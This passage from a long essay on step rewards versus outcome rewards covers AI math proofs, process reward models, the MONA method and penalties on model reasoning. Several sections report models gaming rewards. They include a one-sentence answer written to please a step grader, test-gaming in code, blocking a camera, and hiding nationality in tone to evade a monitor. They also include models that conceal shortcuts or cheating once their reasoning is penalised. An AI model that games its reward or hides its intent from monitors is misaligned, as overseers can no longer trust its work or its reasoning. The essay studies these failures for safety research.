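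Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the base model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded reliably. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore describes the training runs they examined and doesn't establish a limit on what training on results can do.

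Even sharpening matters for premise 3, because a model trained on a wide range of text can approach a problem in several ways, and the reward determines which one training reinforces. Rewarding results favours the approach that succeeds most often, while rewarding graders' approval would favour the one they like best. But if all of the approaches came from human text, graders will recognise most of them, so the kind of conflict that the 3-3 invasion caused in Go is less likely.

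### A proof checker in place of the rules

Mathematics offers a harder test, because no human text contains the solution to an open problem. A proof can also be checked as strictly as the result of a game. A mathematician or a model can write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by its AI on 372 open problems, as complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis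 held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

2^(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. As n grows, this exponent falls below cn for any fixed c, however small. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer stand, though their conclusions may still be true.

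In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. The determinant of a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, a computer can find the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, again ignoring constants, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

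These proofs are better evidence of what AI can find than of how to train it. A correct proof does not show which rewards shaped the model that produced it, and developers combine several kinds. AlphaProof is the clearer case of learning from a proof checker, but it too started with human proofs.

### How familiar the proofs looked

On first reading, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recognised the outline of both proofs that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a highly nontrivial compression step followed by diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. The proofs did not use Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research programme that aimed at the same kind of result with much heavier mathematics. A grader who measured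 progress by closeness to that programme would have seen very little progress in the proofs.

Others emphasize what was new. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays comments from *New Scientist*, including the view of Tom Gur at Cambridge that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. The two opinions are compatible, since a proof can make an old idea work where nobody had managed to before.

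An earlier AI result, from May 2026, shows the same mixture. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than he conjectured. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model invented nothing fundamentally new. But the construction depends on moving to ever richer number systems while keeping the scale fixed within each one. The Decoder cites the mathematician Will Sawin, who wrote that no human had found it obvious why this works.

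In the same *Scientific American* article, Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, gives a more telling explanation for why people missed the disproof. She thinks belief in the conjecture probably limited human progress. If so, experts had the necessary tools but misjudged where to use them. Graders who shared that belief might have approved each calculation in the disproof and still marked down the decision to look for one. Andrew Sutherland at MIT told *Scientific American* something similar about another AI proof, which combined methods people had already tried. He said people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

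In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about games whose players share quantum entanglement, and he hoped to return to the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that an AI proof from OpenAI starts where his paper stopped and uses further tricks to get past the limits of his strategy. He expected to need some time to digest it.

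These examples are less strange than Move 37 was. Mathematicians mostly recognised the ideas in them, but were surprised by the choice of direction or by how far a known method went.

### How quickly people simplified them

The first versions were often hard to read, which is a separate matter from being unfamiliar. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP runs to 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* came with 17.4 million lines. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because Lean code spells out steps that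 a mathematician would skip, but nobody will read 17.4 million lines to learn why a theorem is true.

Simpler versions of the 3-SAT result appeared in the week it was announced. Fortnow's post of 28 October recommended one by Ryan O'Donnell and mentioned another by Shiva Kintali. Both put simplicity ahead of the algorithm's speed. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a self-contained 18-page proof a month later. The main ideas behind its constructions were their own, but they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible proofs.

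People did similar work on other results. Mathematicians tidied up the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and the Mathematical Association of America reports that Sawin also improved its bound. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for connecting the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI and that their own part was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

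Human proofs often need the same treatment. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow responds to complaints that OpenAI's AI wrote its papers badly. He recalls a handwritten manuscript he studied as a graduate student in 1985. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood it properly only years later, after helping to write a different proof. Fortnow also finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them. This suggests that one model could search for a proof that only has to pass the checker, and another could then explain it.

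## Grading the steps of a language model's reasoning

A proof checker accepts any valid step, however strange it looks. Most written reasoning has no such checker, so developers who want to reward individual steps need people or models to grade them. Premise 3 depends on whether these graders mark down unfamiliar steps or only mistakes.

### Three standards for a step

A grader can judge a step by whether it is valid, whether it makes success more likely, or whether it looks like what a person would do. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as invalid if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. A valid step can still lower the chance of success, because that chance depends on what the model can do next. Only the last standard would make step grading resemble the old advice about anchors and corner invasions.

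In a hypothetical example, a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which it does correctly in 60 percent of attempts. In one attempt, it writes four steps.

| Step | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Looks like the usual method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10. | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| 2. Instead, write the list backwards under itself, so that each column adds up to 21. | Yes | 80% | No |
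| 3. There are 20 columns, so the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 20 × 21 = 420. | No | 90% | Yes |
| 4. That counts every number twice, so the answer is 210. | Yes | 100% | Yes |

Adding from the left is correct and ordinary, but it leaves sixteen more additions, which give the model many chances to make a mistake. Writing the list backwards helps a lot, though it would puzzle a grader who has only seen people add in order. Step 3 is false, because 420 is the total of both lists. It still helps, because the model usually notices the double counting and only has to halve the total.

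A step's validity is hard to define after the first error, because later steps build on that error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* therefore gives a single label to all the steps written so far. Under that rule, the solution counts as wrong from step 3 onwards, even though step 4 repairs the mistake.

### People as graders

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on written reasoning. The researchers used school word problems and a language model with 70 billion weights. They trained one version to imitate solutions written by people. They showed another version five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version wrote 96 solutions per test problem and submitted the most common answer, unless a reward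 model helped to choose. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version.

| Training and selection | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Copying human solutions made almost no difference to the answers, but it seems to have made the reasoning sounder. One solution from the model trained on results reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. For that model, the figure is 8 percent if both raters had to object and 32 percent if one objection was enough.

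To train the step grader, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The other reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its scores agreed with people's step labels more often (85 percent of the time) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers.

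Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems and used them to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large sample gave the right answer on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

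The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large step grader to produce the labels because human labels would have cost too much. Step labels produced the better reward model at every amount of data, even when the labels on whole solutions gave no credit for right answers with wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in a step label, which shows where a solution first goes wrong.

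### Why this does not contradict the game evidence

In this experiment, human judgements about steps were more useful than results, the opposite of what happened in backgammon. But the labellers had a much easier job than the backgammon experts. They knew the final answer to each problem, and they had to pass a test on thirty problems before they could start. Their main task was to check whether each line was correct, which is like checking whether a chess move is legal. The commentators on Joe Sylvester's 4-4 had to judge which legal play was best.

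OpenAI also tried to keep taste out of the labels by withholding reference solutions from the labellers, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. Taste could still affect the labels, because an acceptable step had to be "reasonable" and contain only calculations that were easy to verify. A correct step that skipped too much working could therefore get a negative label for being hard to check, rather than for being unfamiliar.

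The experiment also did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The grader only chose among finished solutions, so it could not discourage the model from trying new methods. The result is strong evidence that people can teach a model to find mistakes in problems they understand. It provides little evidence about premise 2, which is about what a learner stops doing when graders dislike it.

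### Labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampled completions. It labelled each step with the share of completions from that point that reached the right answer. Training with these step rewards raised one model's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that such labels measure the chance of success, although developers often treat them as measures of validity. In the adding example, about seven of eight completions from the false step 3 would reach 210. A common rule counts a step as correct if even one completion succeeds, so step 3 would pass.

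Zhang's team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same grader on labels from different sources. They tested how well it found the first error in a solution, with a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. They also tested how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Right answers picked |
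|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, though it had the fewest labels. It was slightly worse than the others at picking answers, and none of the graders beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a grader on only the solutions for which sampling and the language model agreed on where the first error was. It used about 40 percent of the examples and found errors about as well as a grader trained on all of the language model's labels.

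Later methods tie step rewards more closely to a check. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on the proof checker Lean. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards good reasoning about a program only if the finished program works.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. Outside a few subjects, it is hard to say what counts as one step, and harder to judge whether that step is correct. A learned grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more work. DeepSeek did not say that its graders had rejected good but unfamiliar methods.

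Later experiments support the worry about reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on AIME problems with a step grader's scores as the only reward. With a grader called Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With Qwen's grader, the score reached its maximum within a hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistakes, so a grader that penalises only mistakes does not mark it down.

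A model with 1.5 billion weights was unlikely to solve many of these problems, so its low accuracy alone proves little. The rise in the scores is more informative. To measure how much of that rise came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from Skywork from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43 percent of the gain.

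Yet neither grader had seemed sensitive to style before. When the researchers reworded, lengthened or shortened ordinary solutions, average scores moved by no more than 0.04. Training led to phrasings that this test had not covered, much as KataGo's attacker found positions that had not come up in ordinary games.

Adding up the step scores can make matters worse because, as with fixed bonuses, extra steps increase the model's reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that kept writing about how to approach a problem without solving it. The paper proposes scoring a solution by its worst step and adding a reward for verifiably correct answers. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that reads images and text. It analysed the given conditions carefully but drew the wrong conclusion, and it kept its answers short to avoid the grader's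 scrutiny.

### Step rewards that improved results

Step rewards have worked better alongside a reward for the final answer. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as a doctor or a detective does. The reward was the average of three scores: one for a correct answer, one for the share of the evidence that the reasoning covered, and one for the direction of the reasoning. Reasoning from the evidence to an explanation earned full marks for direction, and assuming an explanation and working backwards earned none. A separate language model judged coverage and direction.

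The researchers tested the models on eleven kinds of task not used in training, including diagnosis and debugging. For two of the models, they also removed parts of the reward. The table shows the average gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer and coverage | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Answer and direction | 6.3 | 3.9 |
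| All three | 8.2 | 7.3 |

Rewarding coverage or direction alone added about half a point or less, but rewarding both added two to three and a half points. The direction reward comes close to an approval reward because it enforces a textbook view of how to reason, whereas a good detective may well start with a suspect and work back to the clues. Even so, the models gave better answers with the direction reward than without it.

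The step rewards did not seem to narrow the search for explanations either. In the DeepSeek model, a score for considering several explanations rose from 1.22 to 1.53 with the full reward, and fell to 1.16 when only the answer was rewarded. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human standards stopped a learner from exploring. However, a language model produced both these scores and the training rewards, a circularity that Salimi and colleagues acknowledge. Their models are also small, with four to eight billion weights, so they probably had more to learn from textbook methods than a stronger reasoner would.

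Step rewards may help more in tasks like these because many of the questions have only a few possible answers, so a model can easily be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers with flawed reasoning were very rare in mathematics. But when models had to say which of two responses was better, the rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent for a smaller model. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce that flawed reasoning.

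Other rewards for reasoning have backfired. *CRoS* (2026) examined rewards meant to ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. One of them involves inserting an error into the reasoning. Training with it made models explore less and correct themselves less often, probably because a model loses reward if it notices the error and still gives the right answer. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* found no process reward that worked, and reports that even the plausible designs suited only one type of problem. A signal for linear algebra, for example, was no use for logic.

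### Fluent errors

Many automatic graders mark too many incorrect steps as correct. The table shows how accurately several of them grade correct and incorrect steps. The first three rows come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), which used different problems.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
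|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 91% | 43% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 23% | 93% |

The generous graders accept most wrong steps, while GenPRM and Skywork reject many correct ones. Agrawal's team attribute the generosity partly to the training data. In OpenAI's dataset, 73 percent of the step labels are positive, because even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake.

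They also prove that generosity does lasting damage when a grader chooses among many solutions. If a fraction p of the solutions is correct, and the grader accepts every correct solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones, then with enough solutions the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p at 0.3 and α at 0.5, that is 46 percent, and more sampling does not improve it. A grader that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one does much less harm, because sampling eventually produces a correct solution that it accepts.

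Graders also rely heavily on whether a solution is internally consistent. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the question and showing the grader only the solution. When choosing from sixteen attempts, the grader picked a correct one 66.1 percent of the time without the question and 66.5 percent with it. A single attempt was correct 64.4 percent of the time. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, because a worked solution usually repeats the important facts from the question. But a grader that works this way will tend to miss when a well-argued solution answers the wrong problem.

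*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the twenty largest disagreements over the marks given to whole proofs. Sixteen involved polished proofs with a fundamental error. In these failures of approval, the graders rewarded what looked right, whereas in games the experts disliked good moves. A generous grader accepts strange steps as well as bad ones.

### Right answers after meaningless steps

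Experiments with mazes cast doubt on whether right answers require valid steps. If they don't, rewarding validity may not be safe. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Each training example included a log of a standard algorithm's search for the path. In one version, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log for a different one.

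Models trained only on the paths solved 10 percent of new mazes. Those trained with correct logs solved 79.9 percent, and those trained with shuffled logs solved 83.3 percent, although none of the logs the shuffled-log models wrote made sense for the maze they were solving. On a cave-like type of maze, training with shuffled logs led to 89 percent success, compared with 56 percent for correct logs. Further training that rewarded only results raised the correct-log model's success on the caves from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of its correct paths that came with valid logs fell from 81 to 43 percent.

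A grader that checked validity would have given the better models no credit for their logs. *Position* (2025) cites similar findings for question answering, where models trained on correct reasoning often gave right answers after wrong steps. The experiments show that a model can solve at least simple tasks without writing valid steps. But the maze models learned by copying logs, and no one rewarded them for individual steps, so the experiments do not show that rewarding valid steps would have made them worse.

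### Correct but unusual steps

There is little direct evidence that graders mark down correct steps for being unfamiliar. The clearest case comes from an attempt to stop a grader from accepting too many wrong steps. To produce more examples of bad steps, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from a solution and labelled them wrong if they appeared too early. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before simplifying. They accept that the statement may be true but train the grader to reject it because the usual intermediate steps are missing. This expanded their training data from 26,000 pairs of steps to about 220,000. It helped cut the share of wrong steps that the grader accepted from 69 to 47 percent, but it also taught the grader to prefer the conventional order.

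AI graders of proofs can also penalise an untidy route. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that one grader gave near-zero scores to solutions that presented a correct proof after a failed attempt, while human graders marked only the final argument. *RefGrader* (2025) warns that partial credit is unreliable when a grader cannot solve the problem by the method the proof uses, even if it can solve it another way. Giving the grader several different reference solutions helped. But the main grading error in that study was giving weak proofs too many points, so the study does not show that unusual proofs get too few.

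Grading by sampled completions can undervalue an unfamiliar step even when human preferences play no part. If the model that finishes the solutions cannot carry out an unusual method, its attempts fail and the step gets a low label. The early backgammon programs similarly underrated the slot because they misplayed the back games that followed. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that reward models favour easy, common chains of reasoning over hard, rare ones, which are less likely to be correct on average.

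A consistent bias of this kind would be worse than the proof about choosing among solutions suggests. In that proof, rejecting correct solutions is harmless in the long run because the grader accepts some of them. If the grader always rejects the only method that works, more sampling never helps.

Some developers try to prevent this. One set of grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) tells the AI judge to allow techniques other than the reference solution's. Judges may not follow such instructions. None of these studies tests for a preference directly by giving graders two correct proofs of the same theorem, equally long and clear, one by the standard method and one by a rare method. A preference for the standard proof would hold a model back only where the rare method was better, as the early corner invasion was in Go.

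## Rewarding methods people understand when results cannot be trusted

Premise 4 holds for games, but most jobs have no rules that define a win. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that even StarCraft, a computer game with a clear winner, comes with unwritten expectations, such as a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. They also imagine an AI that has to earn money with a computer and discovers that it can do this with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the reward were based on the bank balance, this would count as a success.

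When the measured result differs from the wanted one, a stronger learner can do more damage, because it is better at finding the difference. Rewarding expert approval may then be safer, even though experts make mistakes.

### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this view in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from Ought, a non-profit laboratory that was building an AI research assistant. They note that many important results arrive too late to train on. A trainer can measure within minutes whether a video holds people's attention, but may have to wait decades to learn whether a vaccine policy was wise. Training on results alone would make AI better at the first kind of task than at the second. They also expect capable systems to game whatever outcome measure they are trained on, for example by tampering with the sensors behind it.

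People trust some methods without having seen the results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had watched a similar telescope unfold in space. They also knew from long experience how motors and materials behave, so most of their method had already been tested piece by piece. Thirty-year forecasting has no comparable record. An expert's favourite method there could be as wrong as the old advice on playing an opening 5-2 in backgammon, and there would be no rollout to reveal the error.

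Stuhlmüller and Byun want to break long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. They describe three ways to build an AI that advises a business:

- Train it on profits.
- Train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, after the supervisor has studied them with the help of AI tools.
- Let it choose among decisions that look about equally good to people, using a forecast of long-term results.

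The third would still rule out decisions that work well but look bad to people. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede, echoing Sutton's essay, that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Training a whole system on the final result can almost always improve any single measure, so developers who keep each part understandable will face pressure to stop.

### How MONA works

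Rewarding good steps does not prevent gaming if training also adds up the rewards over the whole task, because a step can then earn reward by setting up a later trick. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking when the trick requires at least two steps. Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action at step t that maximises

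r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

r(t) + approval(t)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The overseer may be a person or another model. Because later rewards are never credited to earlier steps, training rewards only planning that makes sense to the overseer.

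In one experiment, a model solves programming problems in two steps. One problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, meaning it has at least two equal sides. The model first writes ten tests, each with three side lengths and the expected answer, and a second model scores the tests for correctness but not variety. The first model then writes the program, and the reward for this step depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

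Suppose the model can write an honest program that passes 70 percent of a varied set of tests. It could instead test only isosceles triangles and write a program that always answers yes.

| | Varied tests | Ten isosceles triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when the model writes the tests | 0.8 | 1.1 |
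| What MONA counts when the model writes the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours writing easy tests. MONA removes that incentive, but it doesn't give the model a reason to write varied tests, since the overseer doesn't score variety. The model will probably keep whatever testing habits it had before.

This kind of approval gives the model a fixed score that it keeps, so it can change which strategy earns the most. Potential-based bonuses and accurately measured advantages don't change which strategy is best for the measured result, but if the measure is faulty, that strategy may be one that exploits the fault. MONA is deliberately designed without a guarantee that the same strategy stays best.

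### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the programming task with both methods, using the same rewards and ten runs for each. Models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than models trained the ordinary way, but their programs did better on a separate set of good tests hidden from the models. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

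In their second task, the model had to review loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

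With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to pass the information on through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model described her finances favourably, but when it listed her as English, with everything else the same, the model warned about her "extremely low" disposable income. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's score but hardly affected the score of the model trained with MONA. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

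The hidden code came from the reward for correct decisions, which trained the first step to help the second. The monitor had little to do with it. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

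The researchers also tried basing the approval on results. A frozen copy of a model read each rewritten application and made the loan decision, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The trick came back because the tone influenced the frozen model too. The progress rewards described earlier have the same weakness, since they also estimate a step's value by having a model finish the task. They can speed up learning when the final check is sound, but otherwise they reproduce its flaws.

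A third task used a simple grid in which a program has to push one of two blocks into a hole. It gets 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, so the program can score twice by first pushing one block in front of the camera. The researchers varied how many moves ahead the training looked. With accurate approval, programs trained to look one move ahead pushed a single block into the hole as intended, while those trained to look further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but they could still find a number of moves at which it solved the task without blocking the camera.

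These are small tasks, and the researchers built a trick into each. They also tried a series of auctions in which two AI bidders could earn more by agreeing who would win each one. The bidders explored such deals but never settled on one under ordinary training, so MONA had nothing to prevent. MONA also doesn't help with a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could still flatter the user, and any model could try to persuade its overseer that a bad step is good.

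### Move 37 and the price of approval

An overseer who has to approve each step in advance would have refused Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, but they argue that Move 37 was good because winning at Go can be measured perfectly. In other tasks, people often can't tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is a brilliant discovery or exploits a mistake in the reward. The researchers would give up some performance for better evidence that what the AI does is beneficial.

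Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much an exploited mistake costs. Suppose a real discovery gains 1 unit and an exploit costs 20. If a strange strategy is a discovery with probability q, allowing it pays on average only if

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 20

so q must be above 20/21, or about 95 percent. If an exploit costs only half a unit, q need only be above a third.

MONA does not necessarily limit a model to its overseer's level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the result an expert would get by taking over after it, a model that always picks the best-scoring step does at least as well as the expert. A search can improve on the evaluation it uses for a similar reason. Recognising a good plan is also usually easier than coming up with one, so overseers can approve steps that lead to plans they could not have devised.

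Rewarding only methods people understand may still rule out far more than a few brilliant moves. Someone who works on a project for months learns much that a visitor doesn't know. An AI designing a bridge might want to repeat a soil test because several small readings look odd together. An overseer who sees only the request may rate it no higher than a hundred others, and training would then give the model no reason to prefer it. The overseer could catch up by studying the whole project, but that might take nearly as long as doing it.

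Making an overseer more powerful does not always make it safer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the overseer could ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on whether a step will succeed. But if traders in the loan example noticed the nationality hidden in the tone, they would correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it was there.

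In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still notice and correct. They proposed it for later systems, or for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

### Rewarding reasoning that reads well

MONA requires an overseer to approve what an AI does, but lets the model think however it likes before each step. A developer could also reward the reasoning itself for reading well, but if the overseer penalizes sentences about an action, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out and still taking the action. To avoid a penalty on the action itself, the model can simply not take it.

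*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

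If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone relying on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts as before, even though the reasoning looked much cleaner.

This was a small run, not part of any production model. Cheng quotes Google as reporting that talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it also made them more common, since training on a flawed reward can do that by itself. Dragan and Popa cite the first run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI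 had found a similar pattern in 2025. When they penalized a model for reasoning about how to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating.

Rewarding readable solutions can also leave a model less accurate than rewarding only correct answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they trained a model on school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. They then trained a smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one judged correct. They also had the larger model write wrong solutions meant to fool the smaller one, which learned from them to spot misleading solutions. People found the resulting correct solutions easier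 to check, but accuracy improved only about half as much as with the reward for correct answers alone.

Performance may suffer less when the demand is milder, as with DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language. Developers could also have a second model write the explanation, as with the AI-written proofs, but that explanation might not describe how the first model found the answer. This hardly matters for a proof, because a reader can check whether it is valid. But a convincing explanation of a loan decision could hide that the real reason was the applicant's nationality.

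### Whether the judges can learn

If overseers can learn from their mistakes, an approval reward will not repeat those mistakes forever. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn ideas that AlphaZero had found by itself.

They began by looking for the ideas inside AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search has compared the line of play it prefers with lines it rejected. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. If v is the direction and z is the activity after t moves, they required

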